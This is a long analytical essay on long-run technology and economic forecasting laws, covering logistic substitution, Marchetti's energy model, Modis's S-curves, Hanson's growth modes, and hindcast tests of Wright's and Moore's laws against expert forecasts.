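A hyperbolic formula breaks down before the date when its value becomes infinite, so its users have to explain what will happen instead. Marchetti, Modis and other proponents of S-curves avoid this problem by including a limit in the formula, and they treat long-run progress as a series of such curves.

### Substitution as a straight line

The simplest law of this kind concerns market share, where the ceiling can't be above 100 percent. Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, assumed that a new technology replaces an old one at a rate proportional both to the share it has already won and to the share it has yet to win. If f is the new technology's share and k is a constant,

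df/dt = k × f × (1 − f)

The solution is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, and it can be rewritten as

ln(f/(1 − f)) = k × t + c

where ln is the natural logarithm and c is another constant. The fraction f/(1 − f) is the ratio of new to old. It grows exponentially, so it follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and two readings are enough to draw the line.

Suppose a new kind of furnace makes 4 percent of a country's steel, and 7.7 percent five years later. The ratio of new to old has risen from 1:24 to 1:12, so it doubles every five years.

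| Year | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New to old | 1:24 | 1:12 | 1:6 | 1:3 | 2:3 | 4:3 | 8:3 | 16:3 | 32:3 |
| New share | 4% | 8% | 14% | 25% | 40% | 57% | 73% | 84% | 91% |

The share rises by less than 4 percentage points in the first five years and by 17 between years 20 and 25, although the ratio doubles in both periods.

Fisher and Pry fitted such lines to changes in the production of steel, turpentine and paints. In 1957, the economist Zvi Griliches had already found that hybrid corn replaced ordinary corn along S-curves in one American state after another, starting at different dates and taking different lengths of time. The law applies only once the new technology has a few percent of the market, and assumes the replacement will then run to completion. Fisher and Pry warned that this assumption might fail where part of a market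 is "locked". Selection is also a problem, because a technology that reached 3 percent and then faded would probably not appear in a collection of substitutions.

### The world's energy supply

In the 1970s the physicist Cesare Marchetti turned this rule into something closer to a general law. According to Devezas and colleagues (2008), he and his co-workers at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, analyzed thousands of social and economic data series. In *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model*, Marchetti and Nakicenovic (1979) treated wood, coal, oil, gas and nuclear power as technologies competing for one market.

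With several competitors, the shares can't all follow Fisher and Pry's straight lines, because they have to add up to 100 percent. Marchetti and Nakicenovic assumed that at any time all the rising and declining fuels but one follow straight lines, and that the exception, the oldest fuel still gaining share, takes whatever is left. That fuel's share peaks and then falls. Once its decline is steady, the next-oldest fuel takes the remainder.

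Marchetti and Nakicenovic tried the method on about 300 cases, from the whole world down to national electricity industries, and reported a consistently close fit. Worldwide, a fuel took about 100 years to go from 1 percent of the market to 50 percent. Wars and depressions pushed market shares off their trend lines, but the shares returned, as if the energy system had "a schedule, a will, and a clock". The two researchers inferred that politics, fuel reserves and even the oil price rises of 1973 had little effect on how fast one fuel replaced another.

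Their best evidence was a hindcast, in which they fitted the lines only to data from 1900 to 1920 and extended them to 1970. After fifty years, which included a depression and a world war, the forecast for natural gas was about 7 percentage points off. The result is impressive, but they had worked out the rules for handling several competitors when they could already see the later data, and no new fuel became important during the test period.

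The real forecasts for the decades after 1979 did much worse. In *Forecasting the Mix of World Energy Needs by mid-21st Century*, Modis (2024) redrew Marchetti's chart with data up to 2020 and concluded that the model was "unquestionably no longer valid". The table's 2022 shares are Modis's projections from those data.

| Source | Forecast in 1979 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | Fairly rapid phase-out | About 27% in 2022 |
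| Natural gas | Dominant over the next 50 years | 25% in 2022 |
| Nuclear | 6% in 2000, or 10% in a faster case, and rising | About 6% in 2000, 4% in 2022 |
| Solar, geothermal and fusion | Negligible for 50 years | Solar about 2% in 2022 and growing fast |

The nuclear forecast was right for 2000 but wrong about the direction afterward. At the model's usual pace, a fuel with a 6 percent share in 2000 would have reached about 15 percent by 2022. The most extreme forecast was that oil would almost disappear as an energy source in West Germany by 2000, which led Marchetti and Nakicenovic to wonder what cars would run on. Oil was still Germany's largest energy source in 2000.

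Proponents at first expected the shares to return to their lines, as they had after earlier shocks, and IIASA was still publishing the unchanged model in 2002. According to Modis, a researcher named Stewart pointed out the flattening in 1989. In 2000 the energy scholar Vaclav Smil criticized the central claim that nobody can influence the system's dynamics, arguing that many forces had begun to reshape the system on a massive scale after 1973. Devezas and colleagues described the shares as relatively flat from the mid-1980s, while Modis sees the first departures from the lines in the mid-1960s. If he is right, the data Marchetti and Nakicenovic fitted, which ran to 1974, already included about ten years of the change, but it was too small to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

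Modis and Devezas both got the model to fit the data again by regrouping the fuels. Devezas and colleagues combined oil with gas, because companies find and transport them in similar ways, and the model then fit up to the mid-1970s. Modis combined oil with coal, because both pollute heavily, and got nearly straight lines from 1965 to 2020. But a straight line is much weaker evidence of a law if forecasters can choose the categories after seeing the data.

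### Modis's forecasts

Modis's own energy forecasts changed a great deal between 2019 and 2024. In *Forecasting energy needs with logistics*, Modis (2019) expected renewables other than hydropower to overtake nuclear power by the late 2030s, and to be less than a quarter the size of coal, oil or gas in 2050. In the 2024 version, renewables had already overtaken nuclear power, supplying 7 percent of the world's energy against 4 percent. Modis now expected them to supply 28 percent in 2050, close to the 30 percent for coal and oil together. Part of the difference arose because the oil company BP had restated its data in different units. A forecast that shifts this much because of new units and a few more years of data is not a reliable guide to 2050.

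Modis (2007), who estimates that he has made 15,000 to 20,000 fits, discusses other results candidly in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*. His forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18 percent too low after ten years. When he returned to his curve for AIDS cases in the United States, he found that the official figures had been revised by up to 80 percent. He also thought Microsoft might be about halfway through filling its niche, and preferred a curve fitted to its cumulative revenue. On such a curve, yearly revenue peaks at the halfway point and then declines, but Microsoft's revenue rose from about $51 billion in 2007 to about $282 billion in 2025, more than tripling after inflation.

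Modis did allow for an exception if Microsoft changed so much that it became "a different species", and one could say that cloud computing had that effect. Such exceptions are a general difficulty with his position. He regards logistic growth as a natural law and writes that "a law that becomes violated is not much of a law", but he expects it to hold only under natural circumstances, meaning the kinds of events that occurred during the period covered by the data. A competitor's new product usually counts as natural and a nuclear war does not, but many cases fall in between, and a forecaster who classifies them afterward can excuse almost any failure.

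Modis has also tested his disagreement with Kurzweil over whether change will keep accelerating. He made his first forecast in 2002, in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, and reviewed it twenty years later. An exponential trend would have produced milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018 comparable to the greatest in history, and he saw none. His logistic curve put the next one around 2033, and he suggested that it might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. The missing milestones count against the exponential trend, but Modis decides what qualifies as a milestone. Someone else could date the AI milestone to the early 2020s, later than the exponential forecast and earlier than his own.

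### Why the ceiling is hard to estimate

Microsoft's case also shows how much depends on knowing how far along the curve a quantity is. On a logistic curve, the percentage growth rate g falls in a straight line as the quantity y approaches its ceiling K:

g = r × (1 − y/K)

where r is the growth rate at the very beginning. Solving for the ceiling gives

K = y/(1 − g/r)

All the information about the ceiling is therefore in the gap between g and r. Suppose r is 20 percent a year and the quantity is at 5 percent of its ceiling. It is then growing 19 percent a year, and the true ceiling is 20 times its present size. A forecaster who measures the growth rate as 18.5 percent will estimate a ceiling of 13 times the present size, and one who measures it as 19.5 percent will estimate 40 times. At 20 percent or more, the formula gives no ceiling at all. At the midpoint, where growth has slowed to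 10 percent, the same half-point error moves the estimate only between 1.9 and 2.1 times the present size.

Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, measured the uncertainty in fitted S-curves using some 35,000 fits to simulated data. If the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to better than 10 percent, the error in the estimated ceiling will be below 20 percent, with 90 percent confidence. (Modis later gave the confidence level as 95 percent.) Modis puts total world energy use in 2020 at 62 percent of its ceiling and calculates an error of 14 percent in either direction. Like Cook's simulation, *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) found that forecasts from S-curves tend to be poor unless the data extend past the midpoint.

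The rule is hard to apply because telling whether the data cover half of the curve requires knowing the ceiling, which is the unknown quantity. The simulations also assume that the true curve is logistic. The estimated ceiling is more likely to be too low than too high. Modis warns that fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as the data permit, and that noisier data make this worse. He compensates by running several fits that weight the data differently and keeping the one with the highest ceiling. The Nobel forecast was too low even after this correction.

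A forecast based on a good estimate of the ceiling can also fail because another curve begins. In a section of *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of forecasting methods, Modis describes the early spread of COVID-19 in America, from March to July 2020, as two logistic steps. A forecaster could not have predicted the size of the second step from the ceiling of the first. Modis proposes that one curve follows another most smoothly when the new process is about 3 percent complete as the old one reaches about 90 percent. This rule can help with timing a replacement, but not with predicting whether one is coming.

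### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson described the whole world economy as a succession of exponential curves instead of S-curves. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) uses 54 estimates of world output, the earliest for two million BC. Hanson added together several exponentials, which he calls growth modes, each with its own starting size and doubling time. A slow mode that starts large dominates at first, and a faster one that starts tiny eventually overtakes it.

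A plain sum needed four modes to fit well, and Hanson could not easily interpret one of them, with a doubling time of 58 years. It seemed to be there only because the industrial revolution was more gradual than a plain sum allows. He therefore tried another way of combining two modes, x and y:

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, the formula is an ordinary sum. The economy switches to the faster mode abruptly when a is large and very gradually when a is near 0. With this formula, three modes were enough. The estimate of a was 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.09 for the change to industry. Hanson suggests that farming competed with hunting for land and labor, whereas industry and farming helped each other.

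| Mode | Doubling time, plain sum | Largest from | Doubling time, blended | Largest from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

In the blended version, which Hanson prefers, the industrial mode does not overtake the farming mode until 2020, so most of the twentieth-century economy counts as "farming". Hanson admits that this makes the names hard to take literally.

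To forecast the next mode, he assumed that future speed-ups would resemble past ones. In the blended version, farming doubled output about 250 times as fast as foraging, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these ratios gives a next doubling time of 1.3 or 2.3 weeks. He also treated the growth of animal brains over 550 million years as the mode before foraging, which gave a third ratio and a doubling time of 2.1 weeks. He expected the shift to the next mode within about a century.

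The result depends on the choice of model. In the plain sum, the industrial mode is only about four times as fast as the one before it, and the four possible doubling times for the next mode range from 0.05 to 4 years. Hanson's published range also changed, from one month to four years in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a June 1998 message, to "days, not years" in the abstract of his later version, which says the evidence only weakly suggests this.

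Three cases are very few for a rule, even if Hanson's assumption is correct. If each speed-up is an independent draw from the same distribution, the fourth has a one in two chance of falling outside the range of the first three, because each of the four is equally likely to be the largest and equally likely to be the smallest. Without the brains, which are not economic output, only two past speed-ups remain, and the chance rises to two in three. The rule for timing has already failed in the blended version. If the industrial mode had multiplied output only as much as foraging or farming did, it would have ended in 1976 or 1996.

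Hanson tested the model with a hindcast from 1900. Output grew 37-fold over the twentieth century. The plain sum predicted 35-fold growth, while the blended version, which gives the forecast of weeks, was less accurate and predicted 22-fold. Both versions can also be tested against growth since he wrote. Between 2000 and 2019, the blended version implies growth of about 2.7-fold, as the industrial mode took over, and the plain sum implies 2.4-fold. By Roodman's figures, output only doubled.

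### Telling modes from a smooth hyperbola

Hanson's model of four exponentials differed from the data by 1.8 percent on average, while the best hyperbola differed by 10 percent and reached infinity in 2004, but his model has eight adjustable constants compared with two or three for a hyperbola. How distinct the modes look depends on the axes. When Roodman plotted world output on log-log axes, with time counted back from 2050, the agricultural and industrial revolutions appeared as "gentle undulations" around a straight line.

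A better test is whether growth speeds up within an era. Under Hanson's model, the growth rate should stay nearly flat for thousands of years of farming and then climb, while under a hyperbola it should rise throughout. Accurate population figures for 5000 BC to 1500 could settle this, but the available ones are too unreliable. Coefficient Giving quotes McEvedy and Jones's joking admission that they occasionally made up numbers.

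In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson says his model requires the change from foraging to farming to have been about as smooth as the change to industry, with growth quickening gradually from around 100,000 years ago. This conflicts with the older view that human behavior changed suddenly about 50,000 years ago. He cites evidence that hunters in South Africa made stone-pointed spears 200,000 years earlier than archaeologists had thought, and that people in Jordan lived 20,000 years ago in a settlement typical of much later times. These finds count against a sudden revolution, but they do not favor Hanson's model over a hyperbola, which also predicts gradual change.

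Hanson's model also implies that a new mode exists as a small, fast-growing part of the economy long before it affects the total. He suggests science as an example. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since about 1750, when world output took around a century to double, and the whole economy later reached the same doubling time. A hyperbola for total output does not imply that such a sector exists. It is hard to recognize the right sector in advance because, as Hanson notes, fast-growing sectors almost always slow down as they come up against the size of the economy around them.

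In the very long run, the two models forecast much the same thing. Roodman points out that a cascade of ever-faster modes would also lead to a singularity. An industrial mode of nine doublings, at 6.3 years each, would last 57 years. Nine doublings at 2.3 weeks each would take about five months, and after another speed-up of the same size, the next nine would take about a day.

They differ much more about how an acceleration would begin. With Roodman's estimate of B, the growth rate of world output doubles only after output has grown about 3.5-fold, which would take decades at recent rates. In Hanson's illustration, a new mode first raises the growth rate noticeably in 2041, by 6 percent of its previous value. The growth rate then doubles within about two years, while output rises by only about a tenth. Within six years of the first increase, the economy grows by a larger factor than it had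 since two million BC.

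## How the laws performed on data they had not seen

Marchetti's forecast from 1920 and Hanson's from 1900 each tested a law on a single history, and a forecast can match one history by luck. The costs of individual products allow a better test because researchers can pool results from dozens of products. Three studies did this between 2013 and 2017. They are not independent, since J. Doyne Farmer worked on all three and they drew mostly on one database begun at the Santa Fe Institute, a research center in New Mexico.

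### Six laws and 62 products

Nagy and colleagues collected yearly cost and production figures for 62 products, from transistors to beer. A product qualified if published sources gave both figures for at least ten years without a gap, and the longest series ran for 39 years. The researchers then tested six formulas by hindcasting from every possible date in each series.

| Law | What sets the cost | Result |
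|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best overall |
| Wright, lagged | Cumulative production up to the year before | Close to Wright |
| Moore | Time | Close behind, weaker at long horizons |
| Goddard | Annual production | Worst at short horizons |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Annual and cumulative production | Weakest at long horizons |
| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production | Good fit, large and erratic forecast errors |

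Nordhaus's formula did so badly that the researchers dropped it from the final comparison. It includes both Moore's variable, time, and Wright's, cumulative production, so it fits past data at least as well as either of their formulas. But because the two variables rise together, it is hard to tell from the data how much each one affects cost. Suppose a product's cost has fallen 7 percent a year while its cumulative production has grown 22 percent a year. One version of the formula attributes the whole fall to time. In another, time raises the cost by 15 percent a year and production lowers it by 22 percent. Both fit the past equally well, and small random errors in the data determine which one the fitting program selects. If growth in cumulative production then slows to 12 percent a year, the first version still forecasts a fall of 7 percent a year, but the second forecasts a rise of 3 percent.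 After ten years their forecasts differ by a factor of 2.7.

Together, the other five laws produced 37,745 forecast errors. Typical errors were about 10 percent one year ahead, a factor of 1.5 ten years ahead and a factor of 3 twenty years ahead. The choice of law made little difference, as the typical error ten years ahead was a factor of between about 1.4 and 1.7 for all five.

The choice of product mattered about ten times as much as the choice of law. By the researchers' estimates, a ten-year forecast would typically be off by about 6 percent for a product at the most predictable end and by nearly a factor of four for one at the least predictable end. Beer, sodium, refined sugar and aluminum were among the easiest to forecast. A forecaster therefore gains more from knowing how erratic a product's past has been than from choosing between Wright's law and Moore's law.

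Wright's narrow lead also overstates its advantage as a forecasting tool, because the hindcasts used actual production figures for the years being forecast. Moore's law used only the date and did nearly as well, since production had mostly grown at a steady rate. Goddard's law forecast poorly at short horizons, which is better evidence about why costs fall. Goddard had argued that costs fall only because of economies of scale, in which case annual production should forecast as well as cumulative production. But annual output seldom fell much in these industries, so there were few chances to test the two ideas against each other.

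### How large an error to expect

Nagy and colleagues forecast from a trend line drawn through all the past data, while Farmer and Lafond forecast from the latest cost. If a product now costs 20 percent more than its trend line implies, the first method predicts an abrupt return to the line, and the second treats the extra 20 percent as permanent. The second method was more accurate on average, especially over short horizons.

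Their model is the random walk with drift, with its accumulating yearly shocks. To forecast, they took the average yearly change over the past few years and continued it from the latest cost. If the model is right, the size of the error follows from three numbers:

expected squared log error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

Here K is the yearly volatility (the standard deviation of the random shocks), τ (tau) is the forecast horizon in years, and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. If K is 0.1, then in a typical year the cost moves about 10 percent more or less than the trend implies.

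The two terms in the bracket come from separate sources of error. Each future year adds a shock with variance K², so τ years add τ × K², even if the forecaster knows the true trend exactly. The second term comes from estimating the trend. The estimate is an average of m noisy changes, so its variance is K²/m. The forecaster applies the same mistaken rate every year, so the squared error from this source grows in proportion to τ². Once the horizon is longer than the record, most of the expected squared error comes from not knowing the trend.

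With K at 0.1, a ten-year forecast from 15 years of data has an expected squared error of 0.01 × (10 + 100/15), or 0.167. The square root is 0.41, and e^0.41 is about 1.5, so about two-thirds of outcomes should fall within a factor of 1.5 of the forecast. If a product costs $100 now and has been getting about 10 percent cheaper each year, the ten-year forecast is $37, with a two-thirds range of about $24 to $55.

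Farmer and Lafond checked the formula against 6,391 hindcasts of 53 products, at horizons of up to 20 years. They estimated each trend from only five yearly changes so that even short series would yield many forecasts. Errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it implied. Farmer and Lafond attributed the difference to shocks that carry over from year to year, so that an unusually good year tends to precede another good one. The table gives typical error factors for K = 0.1, before and after their correction.

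| Years ahead | Years of data | Simple formula | With shocks that carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 5 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 15 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 5 | 2.7 | 3.7 |

They chose the strength of the carry-over to match the errors they had observed. When they measured it directly in each series, its average strength was less than half the value they had chosen. The correction may therefore also compensate for other things the model leaves out, such as changes in the trend itself.

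When the researchers raised m, the length of the record behind each forecast, from 4 to 16, errors shrank by about as much as the model predicts if each product's average rate stays constant. If rates had been drifting a great deal, the older data would have made the forecasts worse. This is some of the best evidence that steady exponential improvement fairly describes many products over a few decades.

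The formula also gives a condition for when extrapolating a trend is better than forecasting no change. A no-change forecast avoids the error in the estimated rate but misses the trend, so its expected squared error is K²τ + μ²τ², where μ is the true yearly rate of change. The trend forecast's expected squared error is smaller than this whenever the size of μ is greater than K/√m, whatever the horizon. The cost of primary aluminum fell about 2 percent a year with a K of about 0.08, so a forecaster needed more than 16 years of data before the trend forecast was expected to do better. The cost of solar modules fell about 10 percent a year with a K of 0.15, so three years were enough.

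Products that improve quickly are harder to forecast. Across the 53 products, K was roughly 0.02 plus three-quarters of the yearly rate of improvement. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this. They suggest that fast progress may come from riskier investments or may amplify fluctuations.

### Wright against Moore

The 2017 study by Lafond and colleagues applied the same method to Wright's law to compare the two laws. Of the 53 products, they left out DNA sequencing, which had no production figures, and electric ranges, whose production had not grown. On the remaining 51, Wright's law did only slightly better, and its advantage came mostly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare. The two laws' cost forecasts for a product also tended to be wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts. Wright's law again had the benefit of the actual production figures.

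The estimates for individual products are a reason not to read this result as a success for the theory of learning by doing. The researchers rarely had production figures back to a product's beginning, so they estimated the earlier output from the later growth rate. For slow-growing products, this adds so much past production that cumulative production barely grows in the data. American milk, for example, had an estimated learning rate of 83 percent per doubling of cumulative production. For 30 of the 51 products, the exponent b in Wright's law was above 0.5, the top of the range that Nordhaus considers realistic. Wright's law still forecast these costs about as well as Moore's law did, even though the exponent did not measure how much anyone had learned. A large exponent multiplied by slow growth in production gives the right yearly fall in cost.

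Forecasters sometimes cite this research for more than it supports. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a 2026 study of space launch, adopts Wright's law partly because earlier work found that it gave the best forecasts. It projects that the cost of launching a kilogram will fall from about $3,800 now to $1,600 in 2030 and $300 in 2040 if the payload sent to orbit keeps growing 13.3 percent a year. These figures imply a learning rate of about 60 percent, three times the rate Wright found for aircraft. The study also found that the curve became steeper after 2010, so a forecast 15 years ahead is based on about 15 years of data at the new rate. If launch costs are as volatile as those of other products that improve this quickly, the corrected formula gives an error factor of about 3. The 2040 cost would then have a two-thirds chance of falling between about $100 and $900, even if the payload forecast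 is right.

### Solar forecasts and what happened

Some of these researchers also published forecasts of solar power, and enough time has passed to check them.

Nagy and colleagues fitted Moore's law to the cost of electricity from home solar systems between 1977 and 2009. They forecast 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The ranges show the typical size of error and are not confidence limits. By most estimates, electricity from a new home system in the United States cost more than 10 cents without subsidies in 2020, near the top of the range or above it. It was cheaper in countries with strong sun and low installation costs, such as Australia.

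Part of the forecast error came from the method. Solar costs had been rising just before 2009, but the forecast started from the trend line, which was well below the latest cost, so it included a sharp drop in the first year.

For modules, the error went the other way. Farmer and Lafond started from 82 cents per watt in 2013 and assumed the price would keep falling about 10 percent a year, which gives about 27 cents in 2024. Modules actually sold for roughly 10 cents in 2024, or about 8 cents in 2013 dollars, so the central forecast was more than three times too high. The actual price was still within their 95 percent range of about 6 cents to $1.30. The wide range reflected the forecast's uncertainty, but it also allowed for modules becoming more expensive, so it would have been of limited use to someone planning a power station.

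An appendix to the same paper extrapolated the growth of solar production, without an error range, and suggested that solar power could provide 20 percent of the world's energy by 2027. The share was about 2 percent in 2022, according to Modis's figures, so it would have to grow tenfold in five years. Farmer and Lafond had warned that production seems more likely than cost to depart from a steady exponential trend.

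Together, the errors in the module and production forecasts are hard to reconcile with Wright's law. Production grew more slowly than the trend, which should have kept modules more expensive than forecast, but they became much cheaper. A glut of manufacturing capacity, mainly in China, probably caused some of the fall by pushing prices toward or below the cost of production. Such prices may rise again, and they are weak evidence about learning.

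### Experts against curves

Governments and companies often ask specialists to forecast what a technology will cost, a method called expert elicitation. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared such forecasts with four methods based on Wright's or Moore's law. They used six energy technologies that had both expert forecasts and later cost data, made forecasts from various past years, and checked them against 2019 costs.

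The formulas' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, largely because the experts' ranges were narrower. The formulas' middle forecast was also closer for five of the six technologies. But both methods forecast too little progress for five of the six. The researchers suggest that government policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector, which a formula fitted to earlier data could not predict.

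The test covered only six technologies, over ten years at most. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary by CMCC, an Italian research center involved in the work, quotes senior researcher Laura Diaz Anadon as saying that the six are also correlated. If one set of climate policies made all of them cheaper, they are closer to one test than six. The researchers do not conclude that formulas beat experts in most cases.

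Wind power costs also fell far faster in five years than experts had predicted in 2015, according to *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021). Experts surveyed in 2020 expected future costs to be half what the earlier group had forecast. The bias may be continuing, since *Clean technology cost projections*, a data set published in 2025, reports that many forecasts are still too pessimistic about solar power and batteries. But experts have sometimes been too optimistic, as when they underestimated American nuclear costs.

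Experts may do better when asked to rate how complex a technology's parts are and how much each project has to customize them. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which researchers use data on older technologies to convert these ratings into a range of learning rates. When its developers checked the method against the past costs of onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, the ranges overlapped with the actual costs by 83 to 100 percent. They ran this check on only three technologies, after the costs were known, but the method offers a way to forecast the costs of a new technology that has no cost history to extrapolate.

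*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) scored past forecasts of whether and when an invention would arrive. Fye and colleagues tested nine features of the forecasts, including the method, the horizon and the type of technology. Only the method and the horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were the most accurate, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. However, the events that experts forecast were the most likely to happen eventually. Fye and colleagues conclude that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. Forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, unlike the energy forecasts, which erred mostly in one direction.

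The best-known set of expert forecasts comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, which lists 100 innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight specialists to judge the forecasts, and they rated about 45 percent as having come true. The successes included satellite broadcasts to homes and widespread use of computers in business, and the failures included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

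Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, asked how confident Kahn and Wiener had been. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the forecasts, although it is not clear that they meant this as a probability. Their book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations, which they rated as even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". That implies probabilities between 17 and 83 percent, so they presumably put each of the 100 forecasts on the main list above 83 percent. On this reading, Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident. As with Kurzweil's predictions, nobody scored a rival forecaster on the same questions, so it is hard to say how much skill their 45 percent success rate reflects.

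Accuracy varied greatly by field. Albright found that about 80 percent of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but could not explain why. A plausible reason is that computing costs fell quickly and steadily for decades, so almost anything that depended only on cheaper computing eventually became affordable.

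### Missing failures

All the cost tests depend on which products got into the database. If researchers publish cost curves only for technologies that succeeded, a law tested on those curves will look more reliable than it is. Lafond and colleagues say their data probably have a strong sample bias because they come from experience curves that others had already chosen to publish. The Santa Fe Institute also invited volunteers to contribute data.

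The sample is lopsided in other ways too. Of Farmer and Lafond's 53 products, 39 are chemicals or metals, and many of the chemical series come from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group, which was promoting the experience curve. Those series cover a period when output and productivity were growing quickly, and they end before the 1973 oil crisis, which raised the cost of making many chemicals.

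The database contains products that stalled. Nagy and colleagues kept them, but Farmer and Lafond removed 13 of their initial 66 products, including crude oil, gasoline, corn and nuclear electricity, because their costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. This removed six of the ten energy technologies.

Excluding a product whose cost had no trend does little to make the method look more accurate. The expected error depends on K, τ and m, not on the trend, so a flat cost can be as easy to forecast as a falling one. Farmer and Lafond removed refined sugar because it was not improving, though it was among the most predictable products in Nagy and colleagues' study.

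Products that improve for some years and then stop are a more serious problem. Farmer and Lafond decided which products were improving by looking at the whole series, including the years they were going to forecast. Suppose a product got cheaper for ten years and then more expensive for ten. A forecast made in year ten would have had a large error, but the product shows no significant improvement over all twenty years, so the researchers would have removed it, along with its error. The published errors are therefore probably somewhat smaller than those a forecaster would make when judging from past data alone whether a technology is improving.

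Even among the products that passed, progress at the longest horizons tended to be slightly slower than forecast. Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias at horizons of up to 11 years and some evidence of bias beyond that, where they had fewer products to test. They got similar results when they repeated the analysis on random halves of the sample, so the findings do not depend on a handful of products. But this check does not cover products that never entered the database. A technology abandoned after six years would not have met the first study's ten-year minimum, and one that never reached the market would have had no costs to record.

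### Beyond unit cost

The tests cover only inflation-adjusted unit costs, over at most about 20 years. They don't compare exponentials with S-curves or hyperbolas, because none of the six formulas has a ceiling or reaches infinity at a finite date. The slower progress at long horizons might be a faint sign of S-curves or an effect of the small number of products.

Unit cost can also miss much of what people mean by progress. A 1950 television and a 1970 one each count as one unit, although the later one was better. The same problem affects transistors, which became faster as well as cheaper. Farmer and Lafond think better units would make the forecasts more accurate, but they did not have the data to adjust for quality. Improvements in quality can also hide or exaggerate a trend. Safer and cleaner power stations cost more to build, so the extra safety looks like a step backward on a chart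 of cost alone.

The formula for errors also assumes that the forecaster has chosen the right kind of model. A forecaster has to decide, for instance, whether factories in one country learn from production in another, and whether different designs share one learning curve. *The structure of technological learning*, a 2026 study of electrolyzers (machines that use electricity to make hydrogen), found that different reasonable choices gave substantially different forecasts even when the learning rate was the same. With a new technology, this uncertainty is in addition to the errors in the table.

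Social consequences are even harder to test, because they are seldom measured every year in a stable unit. The rest of the evidence on technology forecasts is also thin. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* narrowed 5,498 search results from 1990 to 2022 to 25 studies that had applied trend extrapolation in a way relevant to its question. It found no generally accepted best method.

This kind of test is impossible for the world economy. Farmer and Lafond could measure typical errors because they had data on dozens of products and assumed that all of them followed the same kind of random process. World output is a single series, and its early values are partly guesses. Roodman's hindcasts come from successive dates in that series, so one unusual century affects many of them, and there is no comparable series to show whether the industrial revolution was a typical shock.

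## Why forecasters keep proposing general laws

Researchers keep publishing laws of world output and world population, although nobody can test such a law on dozens of similar worlds. Two new laws have appeared since November 2025.

Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, revived the doomsday formula of 1960. They argue that it describes world population well from about 1680 to 1966, and that a different pattern then took over, in which population is proportional to

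(t − 1919)^1.1

where t is the year. Under the 1960 formula, growth speeds up toward an explosion in 2026. Under the new one, it slows down with distance from a starting point in 1919. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues suggest that AI may develop in the same way.

The economist Wim Naudé published the other law in March 2026, in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*. He treats the industrial revolution as an unlikely event that required at least six difficult steps, and he compares economic growth since 1700 to the growth of a tumor. He expects growth to end within 400 years, or about 26 years after someone invents an artificial superintelligence, if that is sooner.

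There are sound reasons to look for laws like these. There are also statistical and psychological reasons why people find them where none exist.

### Sound reasons to look for a law

Some trend laws have worked. Moore's 1965 forecast was within a factor of two after ten years, and simple cost formulas were typically within a factor of about 1.5 over the same period. Forecasters can reasonably ask whether similar laws hold for larger systems.

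Economic theory also gives reason to expect population size to matter, since everyone can use the same idea at once. Naudé relies on a model by Oded Galor, which adds education to Kremer's link between population and ideas because better-educated people have more effective ideas. The model also explains why the link between output and population should weaken. Once technology advances quickly, education pays better, so parents choose to have fewer children and educate them for longer. The theory therefore gives forecasters reason to expect a law that eventually stops holding.

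A third reason is that an industry can progress smoothly even when nobody can predict any one invention, because the results of many projects average out. Suppose an industry runs 100 independent projects a year, each with an even chance of cutting costs by 0.2 percent. Costs will fall by about 10 percent a year, and by between 9 and 11 percent in roughly two years out of three. A single project with an even chance of a 20 percent cut has the same average, but it cuts costs by either 20 percent or nothing.

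The argument is weaker when a few inventions matter far more than the rest, or when one shock affects every project at once. The price of solar modules fell about 10 percent a year, but its yearly volatility was about 15 percent, so the shocks did not cancel out.

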